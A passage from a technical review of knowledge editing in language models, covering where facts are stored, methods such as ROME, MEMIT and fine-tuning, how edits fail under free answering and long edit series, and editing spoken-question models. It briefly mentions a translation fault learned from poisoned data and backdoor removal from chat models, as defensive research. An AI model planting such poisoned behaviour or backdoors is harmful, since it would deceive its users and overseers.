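One reply to Hase and colleagues is that the rewrite score measures only whether the model gives the new answer. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) also tested whether the old answer was gone. They argue that tracing which components affect the output tends to pick out those that extract and format an answer, whereas an edit should target the MLPs that look up the fact.

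To find those MLPs, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the model's states, and chose the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only these layers to change the sports of 16 or 64 athletes in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of weights in components chosen by tracing.

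Edits to the lookup MLPs carried over to multiple-choice questions better than edits to other locations, by more than 40%. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the original answers in that test after edits guided by tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. When they instead gave every athlete in one sport a new sport, edits to most locations worked about equally well. The experiments used fine-tuning, so they don't show that ROME would benefit similarly.

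Inserting a new answer, if that is the only aim, may not require locating each fact. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, a variant of ROME edited every fact at every layer of three models. For GPT-2 XL on zsRE, editing all the facts at the best single layer gave the intended answer in 99.9% of cases, compared with 100% when each fact was edited at its own best layer. The difference was larger on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, where Gemma 3 reached 85.4% with the best single layer and 93.0% with each fact's own best layer, but only 68.2% with a layer chosen by tracing.

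The best layer to edit depended mostly on the model, and a tenth of a dataset was enough to find one that worked well for the rest. The best layer hardly changes from one fact to the next, which helps explain why tracing predicts so little for individual facts. Trying every layer is slow, so the paper also proposes a method that is 30 to 60 times faster. It computes the gradient of the loss for the old answer and for the new one, and picks the layer where the two gradients have the largest inner product over a sample of edits. On GPT-2 XL, its overall scores were about 2% better than tracing's on average, and tracing did better than a random choice.

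Other work suggests that engineers who still rely on tracing should average over many prompts and trace the exact model they plan to edit. Benz and colleagues traced three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and found peaks at layers 12, 16 and 20. In *Moir* (2026), training Qwen3 to follow instructions moved the average peak from layer 8 to layer 14. The peak also depends on the kind of knowledge. According to *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-J's effects peak in layers 2–4 for rules stated as formulas or descriptions, but in layers 13–15 for instances of those rules.

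The evidence for tracing is somewhat stronger in models that also take images or sound. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), layers chosen by tracing gave a reliability of 95.2% on Gemma 3, compared with 94.8% for the last three layers. Choosing layers separately for each input raised reliability to 96.0% but lowered generality from 93.3% to 91.1%. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked better where tracing effects were stronger.

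### A test with a known location

In all these experiments, nobody knew which weights stored a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted facts in known weights. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and trained models with one and seven billion parameters on the people's email addresses, phone numbers and other details. Training on text about each group could change only a randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, and no two groups shared any of these weights.

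They then tried to remove the details of some groups with AlphaEdit and two other methods, and measured how well the changes matched the planted weights. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight ranks above a randomly chosen other weight, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three methods scored 0.515, while a simple gradient method that was given the location scored 0.915.

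The location of the edit also affected how well the removal lasted. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on details of other people, then asked 200 times about each of 100 people whose email addresses they had tried to remove. Many addresses resurfaced after AlphaEdit, and the fewest after the method that used the known location. For phone numbers and driver's licences, however, a method that changes weights throughout the network held up as well as the one that used the location.

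*LACUNA* does not settle whether causal tracing finds the right layer, because Boglioni and colleagues did not run tracing. They used the early and middle layers that earlier work recommends for AlphaEdit. The planted weights were also spread evenly over almost the whole network, so no choice of layer could have scored much above 0.5. Ordinary training may concentrate facts more. Still, together with Guo and colleagues' results, the experiment suggests that location matters less for inserting a new answer than for removing the old one. An engineer can choose a layer by trial edits when updating the name of a prime minister, but deleting a private address requires better evidence of where the model stores it than causal tracing provides.

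### Beyond left-to-right transformers

ROME can also be used on models that aren't transformers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to Mamba, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention.

Masked diffusion language models are a harder test. They start with an answer made entirely of mask tokens and replace them with words over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. Every token can receive information from the whole text, including later tokens, so the last token of the subject has no obvious special role.

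Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with two left-to-right models of similar size. One of these, Qwen2.5, is an especially close comparison for Dream because Dream's training started from Qwen2.5's weights. In all four models, causal tracing found the strongest effect in the early and middle MLPs at the last subject token. This peak effect was weaker in the diffusion models, even for facts that both kinds of model predicted with equal confidence.

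MEMIT edits also worked best at the last subject token. The best layers overlapped with those that tracing identified but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers by measuring the edits directly.

The location carried over, but the editing method had a problem with longer answers. To change Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami", for example, Park and Jo placed two masks after the prompt and optimised the value until the model predicted both words at once. When generating the answer, however, the model may fill in "Miami" first and then have to predict "Inter" from a half-finished answer, which the optimisation never covered. A left-to-right model avoids this mismatch because it predicts each token from the ones before it during both optimisation and generation.

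The standard CounterFact test does not reveal the fault, because about 98% of its new answers are a single token for LLaDA. So Park and Jo took 200 facts for each answer length from another dataset. The table shows how often the edited model generated the whole new answer.

| Tokens in the answer | Llama 3 | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen2.5 | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
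| 1 | 98% | 92% | – | 100% | 97% | – |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 87% | 99% | 88% | 99% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% | 76% | 97% | 47% | 90% |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 73% | 95% | 34% | 80% |

To confirm the cause, they took edits for which LLaDA predicted every token correctly when the whole answer was masked, then filled in the correct first token. Depending on the answer's length, this made at least one of the remaining predictions wrong in 33% to 53% of cases. Since the filled-in token was correct, these errors came from the answer being partly filled in, not from an earlier mistake by the model.

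The correction adds these half-finished answers to the search for the value. At each optimisation step after the first, the software reveals a random selection of the answer's tokens and adjusts the value so that the model predicts the rest. The layers and the formula for the weight update stay the same. Random selections worked better than always revealing tokens from left to right, and the gains remained when the model filled in its answers in a different order.

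The correction helped AlphaEdit even more, raising its success rate on four-token answers from 34% to 91% in LLaDA. Even with the correction, MEMIT's edits with four-token answers carried over to only 36% of reworded prompts in LLaDA and 60% in Dream.

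## How well edits hold in language models

An edit may work on the question used to make it but fail when that question is reworded, when the answer to another question follows from the new fact, or after a few hundred more edits. How often it fails depends on where the editing method stores the correction and what determines when it applies. The reported failure rate also depends heavily on how strictly researchers test.

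### Five kinds of editor

Methods that update weights directly, such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, first search for each fact's target value, then change one or more MLP matrices using the formulas given earlier. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured about 10 seconds per edit for MEMIT and 12 for AlphaEdit on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The fastest methods took less than a second.

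Learned editors, such as KE and MEND, rely on a second network to compute the weight change. That network stays fixed while the edits alter the model it was trained on, so its changes fit the model less and less well, as Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *UltraEdit*. Their own method replaces the second network with a formula. For each fact it takes the vector $h$ that enters a layer and the gradient $v$ of the error with respect to the layer's output. It standardises both, using the mean and variance over all edits so far, and scales the result to give a desired change in output. With the inputs as the rows of $H$ and the desired changes as the rows of $V$, the weight change is

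$$\Delta = (H^\top H + I)^{-1} H^\top V.$$

This update is the same as MEMIT's batch update, except that the matrices are laid out differently and the identity matrix replaces the statistics on stored keys. Gu and colleagues argue that the standardisation protects the model's existing associations, as those statistics do in MEMIT.

Side memories store corrections separately and leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE attaches a codebook of keys and values to one layer. When an input is close enough to a stored key, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the matching value. WISE keeps an edited copy of part of a layer and routes each input through either the copy or the original. Unrelated questions bypass the corrections, so locality is usually high, but reworded questions are hard to recognise.

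In *ALOE*, Li, Xu and Xu (2026) build this recognition into the layer, whose output becomes $Wh + U g(h)$. Each column of $U$ holds one correction, and the matching entry of $g(h)$ is a gate between 0 and 1. They train each gate to open for rewordings of the edited question and stay shut for other questions about the same subject. With up to 1,301 edits in three model families, reliability was at least 95.5% and locality at least 98.1%, but generality was only 22% to 47%. In one of the edited models, the gates averaged 0.86 for the original questions and 0.06 for rewordings, so the layer did not apply the stored correction to most of the rewordings that the model missed.

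Instructions in the prompt can correct a model's answers without changing its weights. IKE, the best-known method of this kind, places the new fact and some worked examples before the question. A system with many corrections must select the relevant one and stop the model from giving its old answer. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) introduces LightEdit, which adds selected facts to the question and lowers the probability of the old answer during generation. LightEdit outperformed earlier methods for long series of edits on three test sets, including ZsRE and CounterFact.

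Researchers who edit a model by fine-tuning usually change a single layer, and small details of the method greatly affect the results. A version called FT-L computes the error on only the last token of the answer, while FT-M uses every token. Yang, Tang and colleagues found that after 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3, the success rate was 0% for FT-L and 75.3% for FT-M.

### Repairing a translation model

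Rank-one edits can also change behavior unrelated to stored facts. Raunak and Menezes (2022), in *Rank-One Editing of Encoder-Decoder Models*, used them on an English-to-German translation model, in which an encoder processes the English sentence and a decoder generates the German one.

For each fault, they paired a sentence that the model mistranslated with one that it translated correctly and that shared a word or phrase. For example, the model translated "10 yards" as "10 Meter" in one sentence but translated "yards" correctly in another. The layer's input at "yards" in the mistranslated sentence became the key, and its output at "yards" in the correctly translated sentence became the value. They tried the edit at every encoder layer, and it worked at only a few.

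The edits did so much damage elsewhere that Raunak and Menezes added a step called edit-dropout, which sets a random part of the weight change to zero. The table shows overall translation quality with and without this step, measured by BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations (higher is better). The unedited model scored 32.9.

| Fault | Test sentences | Corrected | BLEU with dropout | BLEU without |
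|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated translation | 1 | 100% | 32.1 | 28.4 |
| Memorised translation | 10 | 80% | 31.6 | 19.0 |
| Error learned from poisoned data | 10 | 100% | 29.8 | 17.4 |
| Wrong unit of measurement | 10 | 20% | 32.6 | 31.2 |

The error from poisoned data made the model leave out a prefix such as "(DE)". A plain rank-one edit to fix this small fault nearly halved overall translation quality, and the version with dropout still lowered it by three points. Results were similar with a million stored keys instead of 100,000, so a small sample doesn't explain the damage. In the wrong-unit error, Raunak and Menezes suspect that "yards" has nearly the same vector in both sentences, so the encoder edit would have little to change.

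The study used one fault of each kind and at most ten handmade test sentences, so it shows that such repairs are possible but provides little evidence of how often they succeed. Kim and colleagues' rank-one removal of backdoors from chat models, described earlier, is a much stronger demonstration.

### When the model has to answer freely

Most editing papers before 2025 tested edits with teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether it predicts each next token. A model that would have started with the wrong first name is given the right one and only has to add the surname. The test also stops where the correct answer ends, so it doesn't show what the model would have generated next.

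Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, instead tested edits under the conditions of ordinary use. They collected 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and edited Llama 2 to correct the ones it got wrong, resetting the model after each edit. When the model answered freely, it was right 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in the usual test. FT-M reached 61.1%, ROME 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2%, MEND 33.3%, WISE 21.6% and GRACE 1.2%. Average reliability also fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so harder questions were not the main reason for the drop.

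To find the cause, they changed the test in stages, using Llama 3 and 3,000 of the questions. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Instruction before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
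| Language model judges the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

For every method except GRACE, the last change did the most harm. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Another correctly answered "April 1st" and then added something false. Adding a falsehood is worse than repeating a correct name, but a pass-or-fail score counts both as failures. These edits optimise only the tokens of the answer, so the model may never have learned to stop there. If so, including the end of the answer in the training target could recover some of the lost performance. GRACE failed much earlier, probably because an added instruction moves the layer's input too far from the stored key.

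### Consequences that do not follow

In 2023 Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE, a test set of multi-step questions like the earlier one about the British prime minister's birthplace. Zhong's team and Yao's team both found that edited models often failed to use the new fact in the later steps.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, attribute part of this failure to the tests. Researchers typically give the model an unfinished sentence, such as "The British prime minister was born in the city of", and check the next few tokens. The model must work out who the prime minister is and where that person was born without first generating the name. Infinitely many models would answer the edited question correctly but complete this sentence differently, so the edit alone doesn't determine the result.

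Ye and colleagues instead asked edited chat models multi-step questions, as an ordinary user would. They had another language model grade the answers for consistency with the new fact, then converted the grades to a 0–100 scale. Qwen3.5-9B scored 6.4 before editing, 65.8 after a ROME edit, 60.8 after MEMIT, 49.6 after fine-tuning and 43.0 after MEND. When the ROME-edited model answered correctly, it worked through the steps in order 81.3% of the time, much as the unedited model did. For example, it would first name Johnson and then give his birthplace. The editing method therefore has to supply only the new fact, because the model can work through the other steps itself.

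The results were close to all-or-nothing. With ROME, 56.7% of answers received full marks and 24.2% received none. Chat models with better general abilities tended to score higher after the same kind of edit. Some of the pessimism in older studies is therefore probably due to their use of older models.

Because MEMIT's key depends only on the subject, an edit can also change the model's answers to questions about the subject's other properties. On such questions, Qwen3.5-9B gave the edit's new answer a higher probability than the correct one in 75% of cases. For example, after the prime minister edit, "Boris Johnson" might become a more likely completion than "London" for "The capital of the United Kingdom is".

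Ye and colleagues traced some of this to a step size that most later methods copied from ROME and MEMIT. It is so large that the search for the target value produces abnormally long vectors. Reducing it from 0.5 to 0.01 improved MEMIT more than an elaborate set of extra constraints that other researchers had designed for the same problem.

### Why long series of edits fail

When Yang, Sun and colleagues applied 1,000 corrections one after another, average success in free answering fell to 9.3% across six methods and three models. FT-M averaged 40.5%, and the other five averaged less than 3%. Models edited with ROME or MEMIT also lost almost all their correct answers to unrelated questions. GRACE preserved all the unrelated answers, but only about 2% of its corrections worked.

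How well edits hold depends on the model as well as the method. Li and colleagues found that ROME lost nearly all its reliability on two Llama models after 839 CounterFact edits. Qwen3-8B edited with ROME still gave the intended answer in 98% of cases, but locality was at or below 20%.

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to how far the weights can drift. They assume that keys have length at most $C_k$ and residuals at most $C_r$, and that on average the keys have at least strength $\alpha$ in every direction. How the drift grows then depends on how the method treats earlier edits.

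If the method ignores them, each update can be as large as the first, so the limit on total drift grows in proportion to the number of edits $t$. If it adds every edited key to the statistics, the divisor in the formula grows with $t$. The $t$-th update is then at most $C_rC_k/(\alpha t)$, and the sum of these terms grows like $\log t$. Their own sequential update, which reproduces the batch solution, keeps the drift below a fixed limit:

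$$\|W_t - W_0\| \le \frac{C_r C_k}{\alpha}.$$

The limit is constant because the batch solution divides a sum of $t$ residual–key products by a sum of $t$ key products, so $t$ cancels. This requires computing the keys and targets from the original model, not the edited one.

The experiments followed the same order. On Llama 3, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 single CounterFact edits. Adding the earlier keys to MEMIT's statistics postponed its failure to about 6,000 edits, when the weights suddenly grew and accuracy on a sentiment test dropped. The theory assumes that the length of keys and residuals is limited, but they also grow once the model starts to break down, so this failure does not contradict it.

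The batch-equivalent update limited the growth of the weights, which kept Qwen3-8B from collapsing over 10,000 single edits. Success on CounterFact fell from 98.8% after 1,000 edits to 91.3% after 10,000, and generality fell from 54.4% to 49.0%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. But the update did not preserve the model's answers to neighbouring questions, with locality at only 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000.

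Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied two methods that keep working for longer than most, UltraEdit and the learned editor RLEdit. Both standardise their gradients with running statistics, and without this step performance collapsed immediately. The second half of a series of edits worked better when the first half had been applied beforehand. Ma and colleagues attribute this to sample size, because each edit improves the estimates of the gradients' mean and variance. Better estimates keep the updates limited in size and nearly perpendicular to each other, so the model changes slowly and the estimates stay accurate.

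The proof assumes that all edits come from one fixed distribution and that the gradients drift less and less over time. Ma and colleagues checked the second assumption indirectly, by observing that the running estimates settle. The first assumption may fail in practice. For example, if an engineer corrects thousands of sports facts and then turns to medicine, the old statistics could be wrong for the new edits. StableEdit, the improved method from Ma and colleagues, makes some practice edits from the same subject area to get the estimates right before the real series begins.

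### The case for fine-tuning

Yang, Tang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning has a poor reputation in the editing field because it has been run badly there. Editing researchers usually train on one fact until the model has learned it, then move to the next and never return, whereas ordinary fine-tuning shuffles all the facts and goes through them several times.

To compare the two procedures, the researchers divided 1,000 ZsRE facts into five groups and trained Llama 3 with FT-M. When the model learned the groups in turn, its final success rate was 96% on the last group but only 51% on the first. With shuffling, the rate was at least 97% on all five. Computing each update from a batch of facts instead of a single fact also reduced the damage to general abilities.

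They then tried training 160 different parts of Llama 3, from single matrices to whole layers. Almost every choice gave near-perfect edit success, in line with the earlier evidence that inserting an answer hardly depends on location. The choice had more effect on how well the edits generalized and on the model's general abilities. The second MLP matrix in a late layer was usually a good compromise.

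The resulting method, LocFT-BF, made 3,000 edits to each of three models on each of three test sets. When the models answered freely, its success rate was between 98.9% and 99.7% in all nine combinations of model and test set, on average 34 points above the best competing method. AlphaEdit reached 64.5% on ZsRE with Llama 3 but only 2.7% with Qwen2.5. LocFT-BF's generality varied much more than its success rate, from 12% to 76%.

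Part of this advantage comes from having all the facts at once. Yang, Sun and colleagues found that MEMIT also did best when it received all its edits in a single batch. If facts arrive one at a time, LocFT-BF has to add each one to the collection and train again. At the measured 0.27 seconds per fact, retraining on 100,000 facts would take about seven and a half hours. Yang, Tang and colleagues therefore suggest saving up new facts and adding them in small batches, which is reasonable for most uses but not for an urgent correction.

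### Preserving the other answers

The main comparison by Yang, Tang and colleagues also leaves out locality. Jeong, Kim and Kang measured it in *KLOD* (2026) and found that after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, LocFT-BF preserved only 1.9% of the model's answers to unrelated prompts. The model's average score on five tests of general ability fell from 62.1 to 41.9. Yang, Tang and colleagues had found almost no loss, from 57.3 to 57.1, with the same model, layer and number of edits. On ZsRE, both groups found that general abilities survived. The claim that fine-tuning leaves these abilities intact is therefore much better supported for ZsRE than for CounterFact.

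Jeong and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which rewards a higher probability for the new answer regardless of what happens to the alternatives. Suppose the model gives Theresa May a probability of 60%, David Cameron 20%, and Gordon Brown and Boris Johnson 10% each. An edit that raises Johnson to 85% leaves 15% for the others. To keep their proportions the same, the edit should give May 10%, Cameron 3.3% and Brown 1.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning could give all 15% to an unrelated word without penalty, and it continues to push Johnson towards 100%.

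KLOD adds the missing constraints. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct next token in the new answer, $q$ the probabilities of all other tokens rescaled to add up to one, and $P$ the model's full predictions at earlier positions in the prompt. With a subscript 0 for the unedited model, the objective, averaged over the relevant positions, is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \operatorname{logit}(0.85) - \operatorname{logit}(p)\bigr) + 0.6\,D_{\text{KL}}(q_0\,\|\,q) + 1.2\,D_{\text{KL}}(P_0\,\|\,P),$$

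where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term becomes zero once the new token reaches 85%.

With this objective, locality on CounterFact rose to 44.8% and the general-ability score to 60.8, while reliability stayed at 99.7%. Generality fell from 55.8% to 47.4%. On Qwen2.5, both generality and locality improved, but locality reached only 29.5%. Even in the best of these results, more than half of the unrelated answers on CounterFact changed.

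Other locality tests could have missed such damage. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu and colleagues describe a common test that compares only two answers. After an edit changes one person's workplace from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the model is asked where a colleague in Illinois works. It passes if it gives Illinois a higher probability than Massachusetts, even if its top answer has become absurd.

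Teacher forcing distorts locality scores too, because a model given "Massachusetts" can add "Institute of Technology" without having learned where the person works. An unedited Llama 3 predicted 37.6% of the answer tokens correctly for facts it had not learned, and 40.6% for facts it had. Liu and colleagues found that such scores barely change when an engineer strengthens the part of the formula that protects other knowledge. They recommend comparing full output probabilities, which tracks that change much better. KLOD does well by this kind of measure, with a divergence from the original model of 1.1 at the answer on unrelated prompts, compared with 10.1 for LocFT-BF.

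### The largest number of edits

The highest published number of edits is two million, on UltraEditBench, a set of questions that Gu and colleagues generated from Wikidata. They report that UltraEdit remained accurate and the model stable at that scale. Yang, Tang and colleagues tested UltraEdit more strictly by having Llama 3 answer freely after 3,000 ZsRE edits, and found that only 34.9% of the corrections worked. Beyond 20,000 edits, the model's general abilities declined sharply.

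The largest set of edits evaluated under those stricter tests is the 100,000 ZsRE facts that Yang, Tang and colleagues trained into Qwen2.5-72B using LocFT-BF. Success was 99.8% and generality 57.6%, and the general-ability score fell only from 64.8 to 62.5. But the model learned these facts together, over several passes. The longest series of edits made strictly one at a time, with a comparable check, is the 10,000 that Liu and colleagues applied to Qwen3-8B.

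Side memories have handled somewhat longer series of edits. *MEMOIR* (2025), which writes each correction to a different part of an added memory, made 15,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 with 87% reliability, 78% generality and 98% locality. In the same test, AlphaEdit's reliability was 2% and GRACE's was 99%. But almost none of GRACE's edits worked when Yang, Sun and colleagues let the model answer freely, so MEMOIR's reliability could also be lower in ordinary use.

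## Editing facts that are asked about in speech

The language-model edits described so far start from a typed question. An audio-language model can also take a spoken question, but it must recognise the name in the recording before it can use any stored fact. The main study of editing audio-language models uses Qwen2-Audio. In this model, an audio encoder that began as part of the speech recogniser Whisper processes the recording. A modality connector turns the encoder's output into a shorter series of vectors, which a language model then processes together with any typed text.

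A wrong answer can start at any of the three stages. Suppose someone asks aloud for the capital of Metropolitan France and the model answers "Lyon". The encoder may have confused the name with another, or the connector may have passed it on in a form that the language model doesn't associate with the typed name. The language model may also have learned the wrong fact. The user hears the same answer in all three cases, but each needs a different repair.

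Sound also isn't divided into tokens, so no encoder frame is an obvious counterpart to the subject's last token, from which ROME takes its key. According to *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026), the model's encoder represents a recording padded to 30 seconds as 1,500 frames and passes them through 32 layers. The connector then averages the frames in pairs, leaving 750 vectors. A name that takes 1.2 seconds to say therefore occupies about 60 frames in the encoder and 30 positions in the language model.

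### Tracing a spoken name

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026) adapted causal tracing to speech. They used a speech synthesiser to read out prompts such as "Metropolitan France's capital" and added a typed instruction to complete the sentence. They traced only prompts that Qwen2-Audio completed correctly, 200 from CounterFact and 250 from Known-1000, a set of facts that GPT-2 XL predicts correctly.

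The clean run is the same as with text. For the corrupted run, a forced aligner, which matches a known transcript to a recording, finds when each word starts and ends. The software converts these times to frames and adds noise to the subject's frames near the start of the encoder. In the restored run, it restores the clean states for a chosen frame in nine neighbouring layers, and the recovered probability counts as the middle layer's effect.

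On CounterFact, the encoder's states had their strongest effect at about layers 25 to 31. In the language model, the middle MLPs had the largest effects, while attention had smaller effects over a wider range of layers. The last word of the prompt mattered in the language model's later layers. On Known-1000, the encoder's effects were spread more evenly. Chung and colleagues conclude that the encoder and the language model hold factual knowledge jointly.

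The language-model half of this pattern resembles what Meng and colleagues found with typed text, but the encoder half has a simpler explanation. Suppose a speech recogniser with no stored geographical facts passes a transcript to a language model. Noise on "Metropolitan France's" would ruin the transcript, and restoring the recogniser's late states would repair it and bring back "Paris". Tracing would therefore find strong effects in the recogniser, although the fact is stored in the language model. An effect in Qwen2-Audio's encoder likewise shows that the name passes through those layers, which it must do wherever the fact is stored. The nine-layer window also covers more than a quarter of the encoder, so the peak identifies a region rather than a single layer.

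The subject's first word had the largest effect in the encoder, followed by its last word. In text models, the subject's last token matters most because it is the only one that has received information from the whole name. In Whisper's encoder, every frame receives information from both earlier and later frames, so the frames of the first word can represent the full name.

Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, traced the same facts in typed and spoken form. They used SpiritLM, a Llama 2 language model trained further on speech that a separate program has converted into discrete tokens. With typed prompts, the effects were nearly the same as in the original Llama 2. With spoken prompts, they were much weaker and more diffuse, though still visible around the subject.

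Part of this drop may come from the method. Restoring one token brings back a large share of a typed name if it has three tokens, but if the spoken name has thirty, the other 29 stay noisy. The synthetic speech may also have been a problem, since a small version of Whisper got 19% of the words in the prompts wrong. Modica and colleagues attribute these errors to the difficulty of proper nouns, which are the words that identify the subject.

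### Replacing the recording with silence

Noise on the subject tests which states carry the name. Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, asked where information from the recording reaches the typed part of the prompt. Their corrupted run replaces the whole recording with silence of the same length, so the number of audio positions stays the same. They then restore clean states only at the typed tokens and measure the share of the lost probability that returns:

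$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If silence lowers the probability of the right answer from 90% to 30% and restoring one layer raises it to 60%, the recovery rate is 0.5. Dividing the gain by the initial drop makes prompts comparable, whereas the indirect effect is automatically larger for prompts on which the noise caused a larger drop.

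The typed questions asked for the speaker's sex, emotion or language, or for the animal in the recording. Restoring the typed tokens in Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio had almost no effect in the early layers, but brought back most of the answer between about layers 18 and 31. In two versions of DeSTA, recovery rose gradually and levelled off after layer 15, and in Voxtral recovery came even earlier. In all five models, the last token before the answer had the strongest effect.

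Chen and colleagues infer that the Qwen models process sound and text separately through most of their layers, and suggest treating the early layers as text processors to save computation. But they restored only typed positions, so they did not test what those layers do at the audio positions. Chung and colleagues found strong effects for spoken subjects in the middle MLPs, at layers where the typed tokens have received almost nothing from the audio. Together, these results may mean that the middle layers look up the fact at the audio positions and the later layers carry it to the end of the prompt. If so, an engineer who chose layer 18 because sound first appears to matter there would edit too late in the network. This explanation is tentative because one study traced facts and the other traced properties of the sound.

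Replacing the audio with silence suits that second kind of question but would remove too much when the question is about a fact. If the whole prompt is spoken, silence removes the word "capital" as well as "Metropolitan France", so a recovered answer could reflect either phrase. Silencing only the frames that contain the subject would avoid this.

### From many frames to one key

To edit a layer, Chung and colleagues average its inputs over all the frames of the subject's first or last word. If the $n$ frames have inputs $k_1, \dots, k_n$, the key is

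$$k_* = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i.$$

With $\delta$ again standing for the residual, their single-layer update simplifies to

$$W' = W + \frac{\delta\,k_*^\top}{\lambda + k_*^\top k_*}.$$

Frame $i$ then receives the residual multiplied by $\alpha_i = k_*^\top k_i / (\lambda + k_*^\top k_*)$. When $\lambda$ is small, these factors average 1, so the word as a whole moves by the intended amount, but individual frames can move by much more or less. With two frames whose inputs are $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the key is $(1, \tfrac{1}{2})$, so the first frame moves by 1.6 times the residual and the second by 0.4 times.

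An average gives every frame equal weight, which matters if only some frames identify the word. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) studied language models trained on mixed speech and text. They found that the written form of a spoken word could be read from the models' middle layers, typically at only a few of the word's positions. They studied other models and a different part of the network, so the best way to form a key in Qwen2-Audio's encoder remains an open question.

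The update also lacks the matrix $C$ of stored keys. It is the naive update from the worked example with a small $\lambda$ added, so it does not protect names that sound or function like the edited one. Only the multi-layer version has such protection. That version follows AlphaEdit and takes its protected keys from 5,000 samples of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. These may be a poor match for short factual prompts in a synthetic voice, because the projection protects only the directions that are used in the recordings.

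For a combined edit, Chung and colleagues first change the encoder. They then pass the resulting residual through the model's own projection layer, which converts it to the language model's dimensions, and use the converted residual to compute the second change.

### Results of the edits

The editing test used 500 CounterFact facts: the 200 that the model had completed correctly and 300 chosen at random. All three scores use the lenient CounterFact test, which checks only whether the new answer or the old one is more probable.

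| Part edited | Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4 | 24.4 | 76.2 | 29.09 |
| Encoder | Fine-tuning | 97.2 | 45.9 | 59.9 | 61.50 |
| Encoder | One layer | 78.2 | 66.5 | 70.3 | 71.36 |
| Encoder | Several layers | 80.7 | 67.9 | 49.7 | 63.52 |
| Language model | Fine-tuning | 97.6 | 70.0 | 51.4 | 68.21 |
| Language model | One layer | 79.7 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 64.10 |
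| Language model | Several layers | 54.0 | 42.2 | 60.2 | 51.05 |
| Both | Fine-tuning | 98.4 | 73.1 | 49.6 | 68.18 |
| Both | One layer each | 95.2 | 78.7 | 64.7 | 77.60 |
| Both | Several layers each | 82.5 | 72.0 | 43.0 | 60.91 |

Chung and colleagues call the overall score the mean of the other three, but the numbers match a harmonic mean (3 divided by the sum of the reciprocals). The ordinary mean for the unedited model would be 40.3. The choice of mean affects the ranking because one low score pulls a harmonic mean down sharply. Fine-tuning the language model has a higher ordinary mean (73.0) than the single-layer encoder edit (71.7), but its published overall score is three points lower.

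The unedited model already preferred the false answer for 102 of the 500 facts, so in those cases the edit had no correct answer to overturn. These 102 are presumably all among the 300 random facts, making up about a third of them, because the model answered the other 200 correctly.

Fine-tuning the encoder made the new answer win on 97.2% of the original prompts but only 45.9% of the reworded ones, so the encoder seems to have learned the particular recording. The single-layer edit was less reliable but carried over much better to reworded prompts, and it lowered locality by only six points. In the language model, fine-tuning beat the single-layer edit on reliability, generality and overall score. Recent work on text models has also made a stronger case for fine-tuning.

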